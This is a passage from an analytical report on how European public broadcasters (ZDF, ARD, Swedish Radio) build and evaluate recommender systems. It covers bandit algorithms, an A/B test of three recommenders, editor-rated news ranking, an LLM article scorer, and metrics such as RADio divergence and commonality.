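The term sim(i, j) is the similarity of two items. A program can calculate it by turning each item's description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the two embeddings. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If a set of recommendations holds two crime dramas with a similarity of 0.8 and a history documentary with a similarity of 0.2 to each, the three differences are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and the diversity is their average, 0.6.

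**Serendipity** is the quality of a pleasant surprise. It needs an item to be both useful and unexpected, and one simple version multiplies the two:

serendipity = average of usefulness(i) × unexpectedness(i)

*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020), a study of a news recommender, measured usefulness by the system's own confidence in an article and unexpectedness by how much the article differed from what the reader had read before.

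**Popularity bias** is the extent to which a system favours items that are already popular. ARD measures it as

popularity bias = recommendations of the 2% most popular items ÷ all recommendations

ZDF's working definitions are looser. The slide deck *Personalization@ZDF* (Grün, September 2023) describes novelty as how often the system recommends niche content, and serendipity as how often it recommends something outside a user's known interests. This definition of serendipity leaves out usefulness, so a system that recommended programmes at random would do very well on it.

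ZDF does not combine these measures into one score, and their importance varies with the purpose of each row on the page. The team added the popularity measure later than the others. ZDF explains its algorithms and measures on a public website, where it also publishes model cards, short documents that describe what a model does and what data it uses. This openness matters because, by 2023, automatic recommendations produced half of the viewing that started from the streaming service's front page, and ZDF aimed to automate and personalise most of the service.

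### ZDF's experiment with bandits

A recommender that learns from past viewing has trouble with a new documentary because nobody has watched it yet, and nobody will if the system never shows it. ZDF tried to solve this with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Like a gambler dividing coins among machines without knowing which pays best, the algorithm divides recommendations between programmes that have done well so far and others that might do better.

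In a simple version, the algorithm shows the programme with the best record 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks another at random. Each response updates the record of the programme shown. If the new documentary attracts viewers during its few random appearances, the algorithm shows it more often. A contextual bandit keeps separate records for different situations. ZDF's bandit kept one for each group of similar users, so a documentary could succeed with one group after failing with another.

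ZDF tested bandits in two places. One was a row of newly available programmes, which editors had previously put together by hand for the documentary channel ZDFinfo. The other was the large promotional area at the top of the page, where ZDF wanted variety for new users and surprises for regular ones. Editors still filled some positions there, and the bandit filled others. In the first results, the automated positions showed 150 different items a day.

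That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many items editors would have shown in the same positions. It also covers the whole audience, so each user may still have seen only a few of the 150. The bandit shows unfamiliar programmes at random, which usefully gives them a fairer chance to attract engagement, but this helps only for a while because engagement still determines what it recommends. If the algorithm counts clicks as success, a demanding programme disappears after its trial unless people click on it.

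### ARD's test of three algorithms

ARD has published a much fuller experiment. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms on ARD's streaming service, the Mediathek, which reaches about 2.7 million people a day. Most of the team worked for ARD.

They chose three ways of predicting what a person will watch from what others have watched:

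- **ItemKNN**, the simplest, looks for programmes with overlapping audiences. If many people who watched one crime series also watched another, it recommends the second to viewers of the first.
- **ALS** describes every user and programme with 600 numbers, which it learns from viewing records, and recommends the programmes whose numbers best match the user's.
- **Mult-DAE** is a neural network. During training it receives an incomplete version of a person's viewing history and learns to fill in the gaps.

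The neural network scored highest on stored data. Its NDCG, a standard measure that is higher when the programmes people went on to watch are nearer the top of the list, was 0.099, compared with 0.095 for ALS and 0.094 for ItemKNN.

The team then ran a two-week A/B test in April and May 2025 with 109,318 registered users, who received about 1.43 million recommendations. Each of the three algorithms served 30 per cent of users. Of the rest, 5 per cent saw random choices from the available programmes and 5 per cent saw random choices from a list of highlights chosen by editors. In every group, rules removed programmes the user had already watched and news more than 48 hours old, and allowed only the first episode of a series.

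| Group | CTR | Playback rate | Coverage | Diversity | Popularity bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100.0% | 0.71 | 44.5% |
| Editorial list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Mult-DAE | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| ALS | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| ItemKNN | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |

The playback rate is the average share of a programme that people watched after starting it. ItemKNN had the highest playback rate and CTR. Among the three algorithms, it also had the widest coverage and the lowest popularity bias, but the lowest diversity. It took 14 minutes to train on an ordinary processor, while the neural network took almost four hours on more powerful hardware. Similarly, in ZDF's preliminary tests of next-video suggestions, two models attracted similar clicks, but one used an estimated 93 per cent less power to serve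 its recommendations.

The order of the algorithms reversed when they were tested with real users, which is a good reason to distrust rankings based only on stored data. The result also counts against the common assumption that a broadcaster has to sacrifice engagement to spread attention more widely, since one of the three algorithms did best on both.

The CTR gap between ItemKNN and the other two algorithms was not statistically significant. The gap in playback rate was significant but modest. Playback rate also depends on programme length. Watching 6 minutes of a 10-minute clip counts as 60 per cent, while watching 45 minutes of a 90-minute documentary counts as 50 per cent. An algorithm that recommended shorter programmes could therefore raise its playback rate without getting people to watch for longer. Hauck and colleagues did not report the average programme length for each group.

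The results for the editorial list are weak evidence of how well editors choose programmes. Editors normally update a front page as events happen, but this list stayed the same for two weeks. The algorithms retrained every other day. The software picked from the list at random, so users did not see the order or combination an editor would have chosen. The difference in CTR between this list and random programmes was also not significant. A fair comparison would have let editors update their page throughout the test.

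The paper defines diversity as the average *similarity* of the items in a list, yet treats high values as good. By that definition, the diversity column would show that the random lists are the most repetitive, which is implausible. The column probably shows dissimilarity, with a step missing from the definition, but an outsider would need the embeddings to be sure. In an audit, an error like this could reverse the finding.

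### Does spreading attention create public value?

Hauck and colleagues call coverage, diversity and low popularity bias "public value metrics". The random group came first on all three. By these measures alone, ARD would serve the public best by recommending programmes at random, regardless of their content or who is watching. The list chosen by editors, whom ARD employs to judge what deserves attention, had the worst coverage and popularity bias. ARD would never choose the random list, because hardly anyone clicks on it. But that reason relies on engagement, which is the only measure in the table on which good recommendations score better than arbitrary ones.

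This is because none of the formulas measures a programme's worth. Coverage and popularity bias would stay the same if every documentary in the table's data were replaced by a game show with the same audience. The diversity score would reflect the change of subject but not the loss of worth. *Diversity of What?* (2024) suggests that so few recommenders reflect diversity as a social value partly because of this gap between what journalists care about and what engineers measure.

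Another problem is that coverage is measured across all users, so it can be high even when each person sees little of the catalogue. In the study of the news recommender, the top five recommendations covered 77 per cent of articles across all readers but only about 12 per cent for each reader. A service that divided its audience into ten groups and showed each group a different tenth of the catalogue would have 100 per cent coverage, though nobody would see anything outside their own tenth. Coverage is also easy to game, because an item counts as covered even if only one person sees it. ARD could raise ItemKNN's coverage from 78.6 to 100 per cent by showing each missing programme to one person. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) describes a stricter version that counts an item only if it reaches a certain number of users.

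ARD calculated coverage over the pool of programmes its system was allowed to recommend, which according to the paper are usually among the more popular ones. The random group's result allows a rough estimate of how much of the catalogue had already been excluded. If 44.5 per cent of random picks belong to the most popular 2 per cent of the whole catalogue, the pool can hold at most about 4.5 per cent of that catalogue (2 ÷ 0.445). ItemKNN's coverage would then be no more than about 3.5 per cent of everything ARD offers. Part of the reduction is harmless, because the pool includes only the first episode of each series. But to find out which programmes never reach an audience, an auditor would have to start with the rules that create the pool.

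Low popularity bias is an even weaker sign of public value. An election debate that ten million people watch may be the most valuable programme a broadcaster shows all year, but a system that avoided popular programmes would not recommend it. It might instead recommend programmes that are unpopular because they are bad.

These measures are still worth keeping. Everyone pays the fee, so it should not fund a catalogue of which most people see only the top 2 per cent, and a documentary that the system never recommends will inform few people. Anyone with the recommendation logs can recalculate coverage, but outsiders cannot do the same for a survey from a private panel. The measures work best as minimum requirements. A sudden fall in coverage would show that a new algorithm had started to recommend only hits, and the broadcaster could refuse to release it even if its CTR was high.

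The reformed treaty contains a test that is closer to the remit. Under it, culture, education, information, advice and suitable entertainment should all be visible on the first level of the broadcasters' own portals, which presumably includes the front page. An auditor could collect the front pages shown to a random sample of users and count how many contain each kind of programme. Someone would have to label the programmes first, and ZDF's editors are already asked to declare each programme's main purpose in the Format-Compass. An outside panel would need to check those labels, because an editor could declare a quiz show educational to get it a better position.

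ARD's experiment and ZDF's surveys would also be more useful together. ARD assigned users to algorithms at random but measured only what they clicked and watched. ZDF asks people what they gained, but its surveys can't show whether the recommender was the cause. A broadcaster could run an A/B test like ARD's and then ask the users in each group what they gained. To detect a rise from 60 to 62 per cent in the share who say a service helps them understand the world, it would need more than 9,000 answers per group. In a test the size of ARD's, with about 33,000 users per algorithm, more than a quarter would have to reply. A short quiz on current events, given to the same groups, would provide better evidence than asking people whether they felt informed.

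## Swedish Radio's news ranking by editors' ratings

ARD and ZDF can calculate coverage and diversity without knowing whether a programme is any good. Swedish Radio, the national public radio broadcaster, built a ranking system that starts with a judgement of quality. Its editors rate every news story, and a program uses the ratings to order the stories in the broadcaster's app and on its websites. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, gave the system an innovation prize in 2021, according to Kaun and Biendara, in *What is the state of public service media in Sweden?*

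Swedish Radio has about 40 news playlists and websites, including one for each of its 26 local stations. Digital editors used to move stories up and down each list by hand all day. In September 2020 the local newsrooms began leaving this to a computer program, according to an account by Zachrison, then the broadcaster's head of digital news development.

### From a rating to a place in the list

Reporters file each story as an audio clip, usually one or two minutes long. Before publication, an editor on the local desk rates three things:

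1. **Magnitude.** A story is extraordinary, large, standard or light. "Extraordinary" is for the story that dominates the day, and "large" is for exclusives and socially important news that concerns many people.
2. **Public service values.** The editor judges how well the story meets the six criteria listed below.
3. **Life span.** The default is standard. Traffic news gets a short life span, and an investigation may get a long one.

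The public service criteria are whether the story:

- covers areas or communities that journalists rarely cover
- includes the distinctive voices of people it affects
- comes from a reporter on location
- conveys strong emotions
- uses sound to tell the story compellingly
- grew out of dialogue with listeners

The first criterion is close to a duty in Swedish Radio's licence, which required it to strengthen coverage of neglected areas. Emotion and compelling storytelling are less distinctive, since any commercial podcast producer wants them too. All six criteria concern how reporters found, made or presented a story, so a clip can meet all of them without teaching its listeners much. Editors account for a story's importance when they rate its magnitude, which has the most influence on the score according to The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?*.

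The program turns the three ratings into a score, which starts to fall as soon as the story appears. In Zachrison's example, a significant story with high public service values might start with 25 points, enough to put it at the top on a normal day. A couple of hours later, a new story with average ratings would overtake it.

Zachrison does not give the rate of decay, so the following rate is invented. Suppose that scores halve every three hours:

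score after t hours = starting score × 2^(−t/3)

Suppose also that an average story starts with 15 points, another invented figure.

| Time | Investigation, published 08:00 | Council story, published 10:00 | Museum story, published 10:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 25.0 | | |
| 10:00 | 15.7 | 15.0 | |
| 10:30 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 15.0 |
| 12:00 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 10.6 |

The investigation ranks above new average stories for about 2 hours and 13 minutes. The council story appears just before then and never passes it, because both scores shrink at the same rate. The museum story has the same ratings as the council story but appears half an hour later, so it immediately ranks first. If the investigation's long life span made its score halve every six hours, it would rank above new average stories for almost four and a half hours.

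The decay rate is therefore an editorial decision too. A very fast decay would put the newest story first almost regardless of its ratings. An auditor would need the decay rate as well as the ratings to work out why one story had appeared above another.

### What happened on the local desks

Zachrison reported that local desks were reluctant to use the whole scale and rated most stories "standard". If every story starts with about 15 points, the program lists the latest first. The ratings may have been accurate, because most local news on most days is probably of average importance, but they differed too little to be much use for ranking.

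Swedish Radio also wanted its stations to share one standard for what counts as important. Yet each desk rates its own stories, on the reasonable grounds that the journalists closest to a story know most about it. An easy way to test whether the stations share a standard would be to give the same 50 clips to several desks and compare the ratings.

Zachrison told the Hamburg Media School that editors can override the program by changing a rating. This keeps them in control of the list but makes the ratings harder to interpret later, because a rating of "large" may mean that the story was large or that an editor wanted it higher up. An auditor would need a record of the changes as well as the final ratings.

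According to Zachrison, who ran the project, an internal evaluation found that the system encouraged reporters to leave the office more often. Zachrison gave no figures, but later academic research supports the claim.

Zachrison also told The Fix that, in an analysis of 32,600 clips, stories with both a high general news value and high public service values had 30 to 40 per cent more listening. Some of that difference may come from placement, because the ratings also decide where a clip appears and people tend to play what is at the top. If a clip would get 750 plays in third place and 1,000 in first, moving it from third to first would raise its plays by a third. Important stories would probably also attract more listeners wherever they appeared.

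To isolate the effect of the public service values, Swedish Radio would have to compare clips of the same magnitude in the same position, or randomly shuffle the order for some users. The analysis gives some reassurance that the system wasn't promoting stories that listeners avoided. But it can't show that the public service criteria attracted anyone, and listening is a measure of engagement anyway.

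### Ratings as a way of managing journalists

*Managing Public Service* (Rolandsson, Widholm and Rahm-Skågeby, 2022) draws on observation from inside the project and interviews with managers. It found that the project was outwardly about automating the sorting of news, but its most important effects came from the data it also produced about what journalists were doing. Managers came to value this data because it made the newsrooms easier to audit and helped to standardise how they judged news. They had not planned these uses at the start.

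*From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography based on fieldwork at Swedish Radio between 2018 and 2023, examines what happened after the launch and concludes that the main effects on the organisation came from classifying stories. Reporters learned from the criteria which kinds of work the broadcaster valued most, and managers could use the resulting data to monitor that work continuously and intervene. Reporters spent less time at their desks and used sound more creatively to give listeners a sense of place and of someone being there.

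This helps explain how the system could change journalism even though most stories were "standard" and the ranking was rather flat. A reporter whose editor asks every day whether a story has a voice from the community will start looking for one, wherever the clip ends up in the playlist. A test of the software alone would therefore have missed most of the system's effect. An A/B test comparing the program's playlists with hand-sorted ones would have used the same clips in both groups, after the criteria had already influenced how reporters made them.

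Rolandsson's 2023 doctoral dissertation, summarised on Stockholm University's page *Torbjörn Rolandsson*, found that managers used the idea of a distracted digital listener to encourage shorter clips that got to the point faster and had more appealing background sounds. This blurred the line between public service and commercial news work. However, Swedish Radio relied on its editors' classifications, while most commercial publishers automate their news lists with data on audience behaviour.

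### Improvement or gaming?

Zachrison approvingly describes editors asking what they could add to a story to "raise its score to 'large'". At Swedish Radio, this question may lead to better journalism because some of the criteria describe things worth doing for their own sake. The same question would be a warning sign in a production company trying to meet a regional quota.

Suppose two reporters cover the closure of a village school. One spends the day there and learns from parents that the replacement bus doesn't run in winter. The other does every interview by phone, then stops outside the school for five minutes to record children playing. Both clips have the sound of the place, so a busy editor might credit both with reporting on location, though only the first reporter did the kind of reporting the criterion is meant to reward.

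Adding the sound of the playground might keep people listening to a story they would otherwise have skipped, and a radio journalist could fairly call that good craft. A third reporter might spend the day reading the council's accounts and discover that the closure will save no money. That story has no location and little emotion. It could still rank well if the desk treats it as an important exclusive and rates its magnitude highly, but the public service criteria give a reporter little reason to read the accounts in the first place.

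Editors might also inflate their ratings. They have little reason to do so on a local playlist, because one desk rates all the stories and raising every score leaves the order much the same. They would have more reason if stories from different stations competed for places on a national playlist, which was the next step Zachrison planned, or if managers used the ratings to compare newsrooms. Desks initially rated too many stories "standard", which suggests that they were not inflating ratings at first, but they could start later.

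Swedish Radio could investigate this with its own archive. Editors from other stations could listen to a random sample of clips from before and after the launch, without seeing the ratings, and note what listeners would learn from each clip that they wouldn't learn from a press release. They should also count the investigations, because the ratings might have risen even if reporters had gone out more but found out less.

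### What the Swedish review board accepts as evidence

Swedish Radio submits a public service report each year, and an outside review board at the Swedish media authority decides whether the broadcaster has fulfilled its remit. The government appoints the board's chair and members. The 2025 report ran to more than 240 pages. The reports date from 1997, and the board has assessed them since 2007, according to Sveriges Radio's *Public service-redovisning 2025* (2026).

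The board relies on information from the broadcasters and holds them responsible for its accuracy. It rules on whether they fulfilled their remits but, in principle, lets them decide how to do so. On 18 June 2026, it decided that Swedish Radio, the television broadcaster SVT and, with one exception, the educational broadcaster UR had fulfilled their remits in 2025 (Mediemyndigheten's *Granskningsnämndens bedömning av public service-redovisningarna för 2025*).

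Some of the evidence was easy to compare with a requirement. Swedish Radio had to make at least 55 per cent of its general national output outside Stockholm, and it reported 57.35 per cent. It also reported meeting its own target of covering all 290 municipalities in every four-month period. Opinion surveys were less reliable evidence. The share of positive answers rose in a survey on whether Swedish Radio's output reflected a breadth of perspectives, but the broadcaster had changed both the questions and the method. It told the board that the wording seemed to have influenced the rise more than any change in its programmes.

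The board was more lenient about coverage of neglected areas, the subject of the first public service criterion in the news ratings. Swedish Radio described new local newsrooms, temporary newsrooms, trainee schemes and a reporter assigned to scrutinise municipalities. The board noted the lack of specific targets and of figures showing how the coverage had developed, but still inferred from these efforts that it had become stronger.

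The news ratings could supply one of the missing figures, the share of each year's stories that editors marked as covering a neglected area. But using the ratings this way would give desks a new reason to mark stories generously. Swedish Radio's report warns more generally that a measure introduced for one requirement must not create incentives that conflict with others.

The board can detect failures like UR's from the broadcasters' reports. UR had a duty to develop and widen its educational output, including programmes for higher education. Its television hours for higher education fell from 564 in 2020 to 272 in 2024 and 54 in 2025, and their share of programme spending fell from 17.1 per cent in 2020 to 0.8 per cent in 2025. UR argued that developing the output need not mean making more of it, and that an independent broadcaster should decide how to spend its money. The board replied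 that it was judging only whether UR had met a condition set by the government, not individual programmes or their subjects.

Complaints give the board some evidence from outside the broadcasters' control. About twenty people complained about the quality of subtitles on SVT, which now uses a mix of AI and manual work to subtitle live programmes. In a separate decision, the board found that SVT had only partly met its duty to provide high-quality accessibility services. Complaints are less useful for checking the news ranking, because listeners can't complain about a story that was placed too low for them to notice.

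Swedish Radio's online ranking may get more attention under its new remit, which runs from 2026 to 2033. The remit's conditions now apply to the broadcaster's output on every platform. Until the end of 2025, it had to meet each condition mainly through terrestrial broadcasts. Kaun and Biendara add that the new rules call for independent research to monitor impartiality, which would give the board a source other than the broadcasters' own accounts.

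### A language model in the editor's place

Swedish Radio and the French broadcaster France Télévisions started a European project with a similar aim, the Public Service Algorithm. An EBU presentation describes it as a way to build into software the public service values that the union's members agreed in 2012. It works on stories in the Digital News Hub, where public broadcasters share their journalism and use AI to translate one another's articles (EBU, *A European Perspective aims to forge stronger bonds between Europeans*, 2022). The network has 22 participating organisations and partners in 18 countries and offers more than 3,000 stories a day (Papadopoulos, *Strengthening European Public Service Media*, 2026), too many for any team of editors to rate by hand.

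A language model therefore does the rating, as in some experiments with social media posts. It scores each article from 0 to 5 on four values. YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)* lists these as relevance across borders, attention to constructive answers, voices that people rarely hear, and analysis that explains why something matters. Editors can see the criteria behind a score and correct the score, and the system uses their corrections to improve. YEP News has been testing the scores as a way to preselect articles for its own site.

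An article that exposes corruption but offers no solution would score poorly on the second value, although few kinds of journalism are more useful to citizens. Swedish Radio's criteria have the same drawback. Because the model rates finished articles, editors no longer have to discuss each story's value before publication. At Swedish Radio, such discussions seem to have changed the journalism more than the sorting did.

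No comparison of the model's scores with editors' independent ratings appears to have been published. YEP News explains how editors can correct the model but gives no figures for how often they agree with it. The corrections are a poor substitute for independent ratings, because editors mostly see the articles that the model has already ranked highly. If they look at the top 30 of 3,000 stories, 99 per cent go unchecked, including any excellent article that the model wrongly gave a 1.

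A proper test would take a random sample of articles from the whole hub, in several languages, and have at least two editors rate each one before seeing the model's score. The agreement between the editors would show how much agreement to expect from the model. A simple percentage of matching scores could still overstate how well the model performs. If editors gave 80 per cent of articles a 0 for relevance across borders, a model that gave every article a 0 would match them 80 per cent of the time without finding any stories worth sharing.

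## Measures of diversity and shared experience

Swedish Radio's editors and the language model in the Public Service Algorithm both rate one story at a time. But a list of excellent stories can still feature only one political party, and two neighbours can get excellent lists with no stories in common. Researchers have proposed a measure for each problem. Normative diversity compares the mix of news in a person's recommendations with the mix that a theory of democracy calls for. Commonality measures how far a whole population becomes familiar with chosen kinds of culture. Both measures are based on a public purpose, unlike the coverage and intra-list diversity that ARD and ZDF calculate, which would work equally well for products in a shop.

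### Four models of democracy

Helberger (2019) argued in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* that theories of democracy differ on what citizens should do, and therefore on what a news recommender should do. The paper worked out three models and briefly discussed a fourth, which *Recommenders with a mission* developed further.

In the liberal model, citizens know best what they need. Someone who wants only celebrity news and cat videos can have them, as long as enough political information is available at election time. Helberger sees some value in filter bubbles in this model because they can help people become experts in their chosen subjects.

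In the participatory model, citizens should take an active part in politics. They may read different articles, but they should learn about the same issues, in language that suits them. The most common views in society should get the most space. In the deliberative model, people form opinions by weighing other people's arguments, so each view should get equal space and the tone should be calm. Supporters of the critical model think that calm, balanced debate can hide inequality. They would give the most space to marginalised people and allow them to sound angry.

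Suppose a council plans to demolish a housing estate. A liberal recommender would show the story mainly to people who follow housing news. A participatory one would show it to everyone, with the majority's view most prominent. A deliberative one would present the council's case alongside the tenants' case, and a critical one would lead with the tenants' case.

### Five comparisons

*Recommenders with a mission* turned these models into five metrics. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) then rewrote all five in a common form. Each metric compares a distribution describing a reader's recommendations, such as the percentages of articles on different topics, with a reference distribution. The score, called a divergence, is low when the two are similar. The table shows the target divergence for each model, with calibration split into topic and complexity.

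| Metric | What it compares with the recommendations | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Topics the reader chose in the past | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Difficulty of the articles the reader chose in the past | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News events recommended to another reader | High | Low | Low | – |
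| Activation | Strength of emotion in all available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | Viewpoints in all available articles | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | Minority and majority people in all available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

For representation, the target mix of viewpoints also depends on the model. It matches the supply of news under the participatory model, gives viewpoints equal shares under the deliberative model, and reverses the supply's proportions under the critical model. Some of the other entries are debatable. *Recommenders with a mission* set low fragmentation as the target for the critical model, on the grounds that everyone should hear about imbalances of power, but the later table leaves that entry blank.

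RADio calculates the score with a formula called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the reference, Q is the recommendations and M is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x) / M(x))

score = √JS

The sums run over all categories x, such as political parties. The score is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Because people are less likely to see articles further down a list, RADio gives each recommended article a weight of 1 divided by its rank. The top article therefore counts four times as much as the fourth.

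### The same articles with a different reference

Suppose that 60 per cent of party mentions in the day's news are of party A, 30 per cent of party B and 10 per cent of party C. A reader gets four articles, which mention A, B, A and C in that order. Their weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so party A has 64 per cent of the total weight, B has 24 per cent and C has 12 per cent. If the recommender reverses the order, A has 36 per cent, B has 16 per cent and C has 48 per cent.

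| Reference (A, B, C) | Score for A, B, A, C | Score for C, A, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| Day's news: 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Equal shares: 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Inverse of the day's news: 11%, 22%, 67% | 0.55 | 0.25 |

An editor who follows the participatory model would choose the first order because it is closer to the day's news, while one who follows the deliberative or critical model would choose the second. The articles and the formula are the same in each case, so the choice of reference determines which list is better. That choice is political, and an auditor who receives only the scores can't evaluate it.

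The day's news is not necessarily a neutral reference. If the newsroom neglects party C, a recommender can score a perfect 0 by neglecting it too. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics cannot detect a skewed supply, and they suggest outside references, such as competitors' output or the parties' shares in government. Choosing among these raises the same issue as the argument over whether the BBC should divide airtime by poll support or by seats, which no formula can settle.

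High scores are harder to interpret than low ones because the score measures how far apart two distributions are, but not the direction of the difference. In the example, a list that mentioned only party A would score 0.49 against the day's news, higher than the list that put party C first. *D-RDW* (2025), which tests a recommender on Danish news, aims for large divergence because the parties' shares in its data are unequal. The divergence score alone would not prevent the method from favouring the largest party, but the method also steers its choices towards a target mix, which should.

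Activation has the same weakness. The version in *Recommenders with a mission* was positive when the recommendations were more emotional than the supply and negative when they were calmer. RADio's version dropped the sign so that all the metrics would run from 0 to 1. A high score is the goal under the critical model, but a list of unusually calm articles could now achieve one. An auditor should therefore ask for the distributions of the recommendations and the supply as well as the score.

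### Teaching software to recognise a minority voice

Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in a longer version of *RADio*, tested the metrics on records from MSN News, Microsoft's news service, for October and November 2019. They compared four neural recommenders with a list of the most popular articles and a random selection. The neural recommenders had representation scores between 0.12 and 0.14, so an editor has little reason to prefer one over another. The random selection scored 0.26 and had the highest divergence on every metric.

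A high average RADio score may reflect noise rather than more space for neglected views. RADio scores each list separately, and a short random list can differ a lot from the supply by chance, even though random picks mirror the supply when averaged over thousands of readers. An editor who followed the critical model and read the results literally would choose random recommendations, a conclusion Vrijenhoek and colleagues reject.

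The scores also depend on how narrow the news categories are. With broad categories such as "sports", the calibration score was around 0.6, where a lower score means a closer match to readers' interests. With subcategories such as American football and baseball, it was around 0.8 for the same recommendations. A publisher could therefore make its recommendations appear better matched by using broader categories.

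Errors in labelling articles are a more serious problem. To calculate alternative voices, the software searched each article for people's names and counted anyone without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice. A little-known white businessman would count as a minority voice, while a famous Black politician would not. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call the method "largely oversimplified" and had no correct labels to check it against. For representation, the software counted mentions of politicians and parties, but an article may mention a party only to attack it. The formula also treats all parties as equally different from each other, so replacing one left-wing party with another counts the same as replacing it with a far-right party.

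Better language models should reduce some of these errors, but people would still have to agree on who counts as a minority. *Diversity of What?* reports that the Dutch public broadcaster avoids classifiers by surveying viewers daily. Viewers score programmes they have recently watched on criteria such as whether the programme included several perspectives. The broadcaster combines the answers into a "public value score" and balances it against personal relevance in its recommendations. Viewers may notice whether a programme attacked a party or let it present its views, though their own politics will influence their answers.

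### Commonality

RADio's fragmentation metric measures whether people hear about the same events. In *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022) set out to measure something similar for films, music and books, starting from three principles of public service media: universality, diversity and citizenship. They argued that existing diversity metrics miss what a population has in common because they score each person's list separately and then average the scores.

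To calculate commonality, editors first choose categories that deserve more attention, such as films by women. The program then estimates each user's familiarity with a category:

familiarity = Σ (probability that the user stops at rank k) × (share of the category's items in the top k)

The sum runs over every rank k. If a category has four films and a user looks through a list that contains two of them, the user's familiarity is 0.5. The commonality of the category is the product of all the users' familiarities:

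commonality = familiarity of user 1 × familiarity of user 2 × … × familiarity of user m

If two users both have a familiarity of 0.5, commonality is 0.25. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but commonality falls to 0.09. An average lets a user who has seen a lot offset one who has seen almost nothing, so it is a poor way to judge a service with a duty to reach everyone. The BBC's use of average click-through rates had a similar weakness.

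The product is sensitive to users who miss out. If one user's familiarity falls to a tenth of its previous level, commonality does too, whether there are two users or two million. Commonality also becomes tiny in any large population. With 6,040 users who each have a familiarity of 0.99, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁷. It is therefore useful for comparing systems with the same users, but the score means little to the public.

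Commonality also doesn't measure whether users have seen the same items. In the example with four films, one user could see the first two and the other user could see the last two. Each would have a familiarity of 0.5 and commonality would be 0.25, the same as if they had seen the same pair. They would share some knowledge of films by women, but there would be no film that both had seen. A version of fragmentation that compared individual films would detect this, so a broadcaster that cares about shared conversation needs both kinds of measure.

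### Does personalisation reduce commonality?

Ferraro and colleagues compared more than twenty algorithms on a public dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users. The categories they chose included films by women, independent films, non-English films, and films from regions such as West Africa and South Asia.

The algorithm that best predicted people's tastes had very low commonality, while random recommendations scored much higher. Across all the algorithms, the more accurate ones tended to have lower commonality (rank correlation −0.45). This is plausibly because a personalised system shows West African films to people who already like them, whereas a random one gives everyone the same chance of finding them.

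Later results don't support treating this as a general drawback of personalisation. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison and added music and books. The correlation between accuracy and commonality was −0.21 for films, 0.45 for music and 0.07 for books, so in music the more accurate systems tended to have higher commonality. The film correlation was probably weaker than before because the method of combining categories changed. The later study ranked the systems within each category and combined the ranks, whereas the earlier one took an average, which one category with a much larger value can dominate.

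Commonality also overlaps with existing measures. A version of intra-list diversity that accounts for rank ordered the systems fairly similarly to commonality, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.85. The older measure might often be enough for choosing between algorithms. Commonality's main advantage is that it shows which of the chosen categories people are missing.

A service can raise commonality without giving up personalisation. Ferraro and colleagues mixed items from the chosen categories into each person's usual list, with a setting for how often to insert them. Inserting more of these items raised commonality and gradually lowered accuracy. Like λ in the weighted formula at the start, the setting lets a broadcaster choose the trade-off between the two and lets an auditor see that choice.

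All these experiments assume that people become familiar with a film when it appears in a list they are shown. But people scroll past recommendations, and seeing a poster for a Senegalese film teaches them little about Senegal. Ferraro and colleagues concede that they have no later outcome to validate commonality against. A broadcaster could measure one by randomly assigning users to lists with high or low commonality, then asking them months later which films they had watched and talked about.

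### Who chooses the model and the categories

Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of model to the media organisation. They recommend that editors, engineers, managers and business staff agree on the recommender's purpose, then decide what to measure, what to compare it with and how much divergence they want.

*Diversity of What?*, which draws on interviews with twelve staff at the Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, shows that this agreement may be hard to reach. Even within the broadcaster, people meant different things by diversity. One employee tended to think of diversity as not giving everyone the same recommendations, and of pluralism as seeing a topic from several perspectives, but said that colleagues mixed the two ideas. Giving people different recommendations means high fragmentation in RADio's terms, which is undesirable under the participatory and deliberative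 models. Another employee suggested representing parties according to their share in government.

*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that research on news recommenders relies too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories and should also include agonism, which treats lasting conflict between opponents as a normal part of democracy. An agonist might want readers to see a fierce argument that never reaches agreement, and neither equal shares for each viewpoint nor a calm tone would guarantee that.

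Ferraro and colleagues want editors to choose the categories for commonality, guided by communities that know the culture well. This is better than having software promote statistically rare items, which may be rare because nobody wants them. But such communities disagree among themselves, so somebody still has to decide whose advice to follow. The process Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe doesn't include readers. A public broadcaster could consult its audience on the model and categories, then publish its choices and reasons before calculating any scores. Otherwise it could try several references and report the one that gives the best score.

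### What a live newsletter could use

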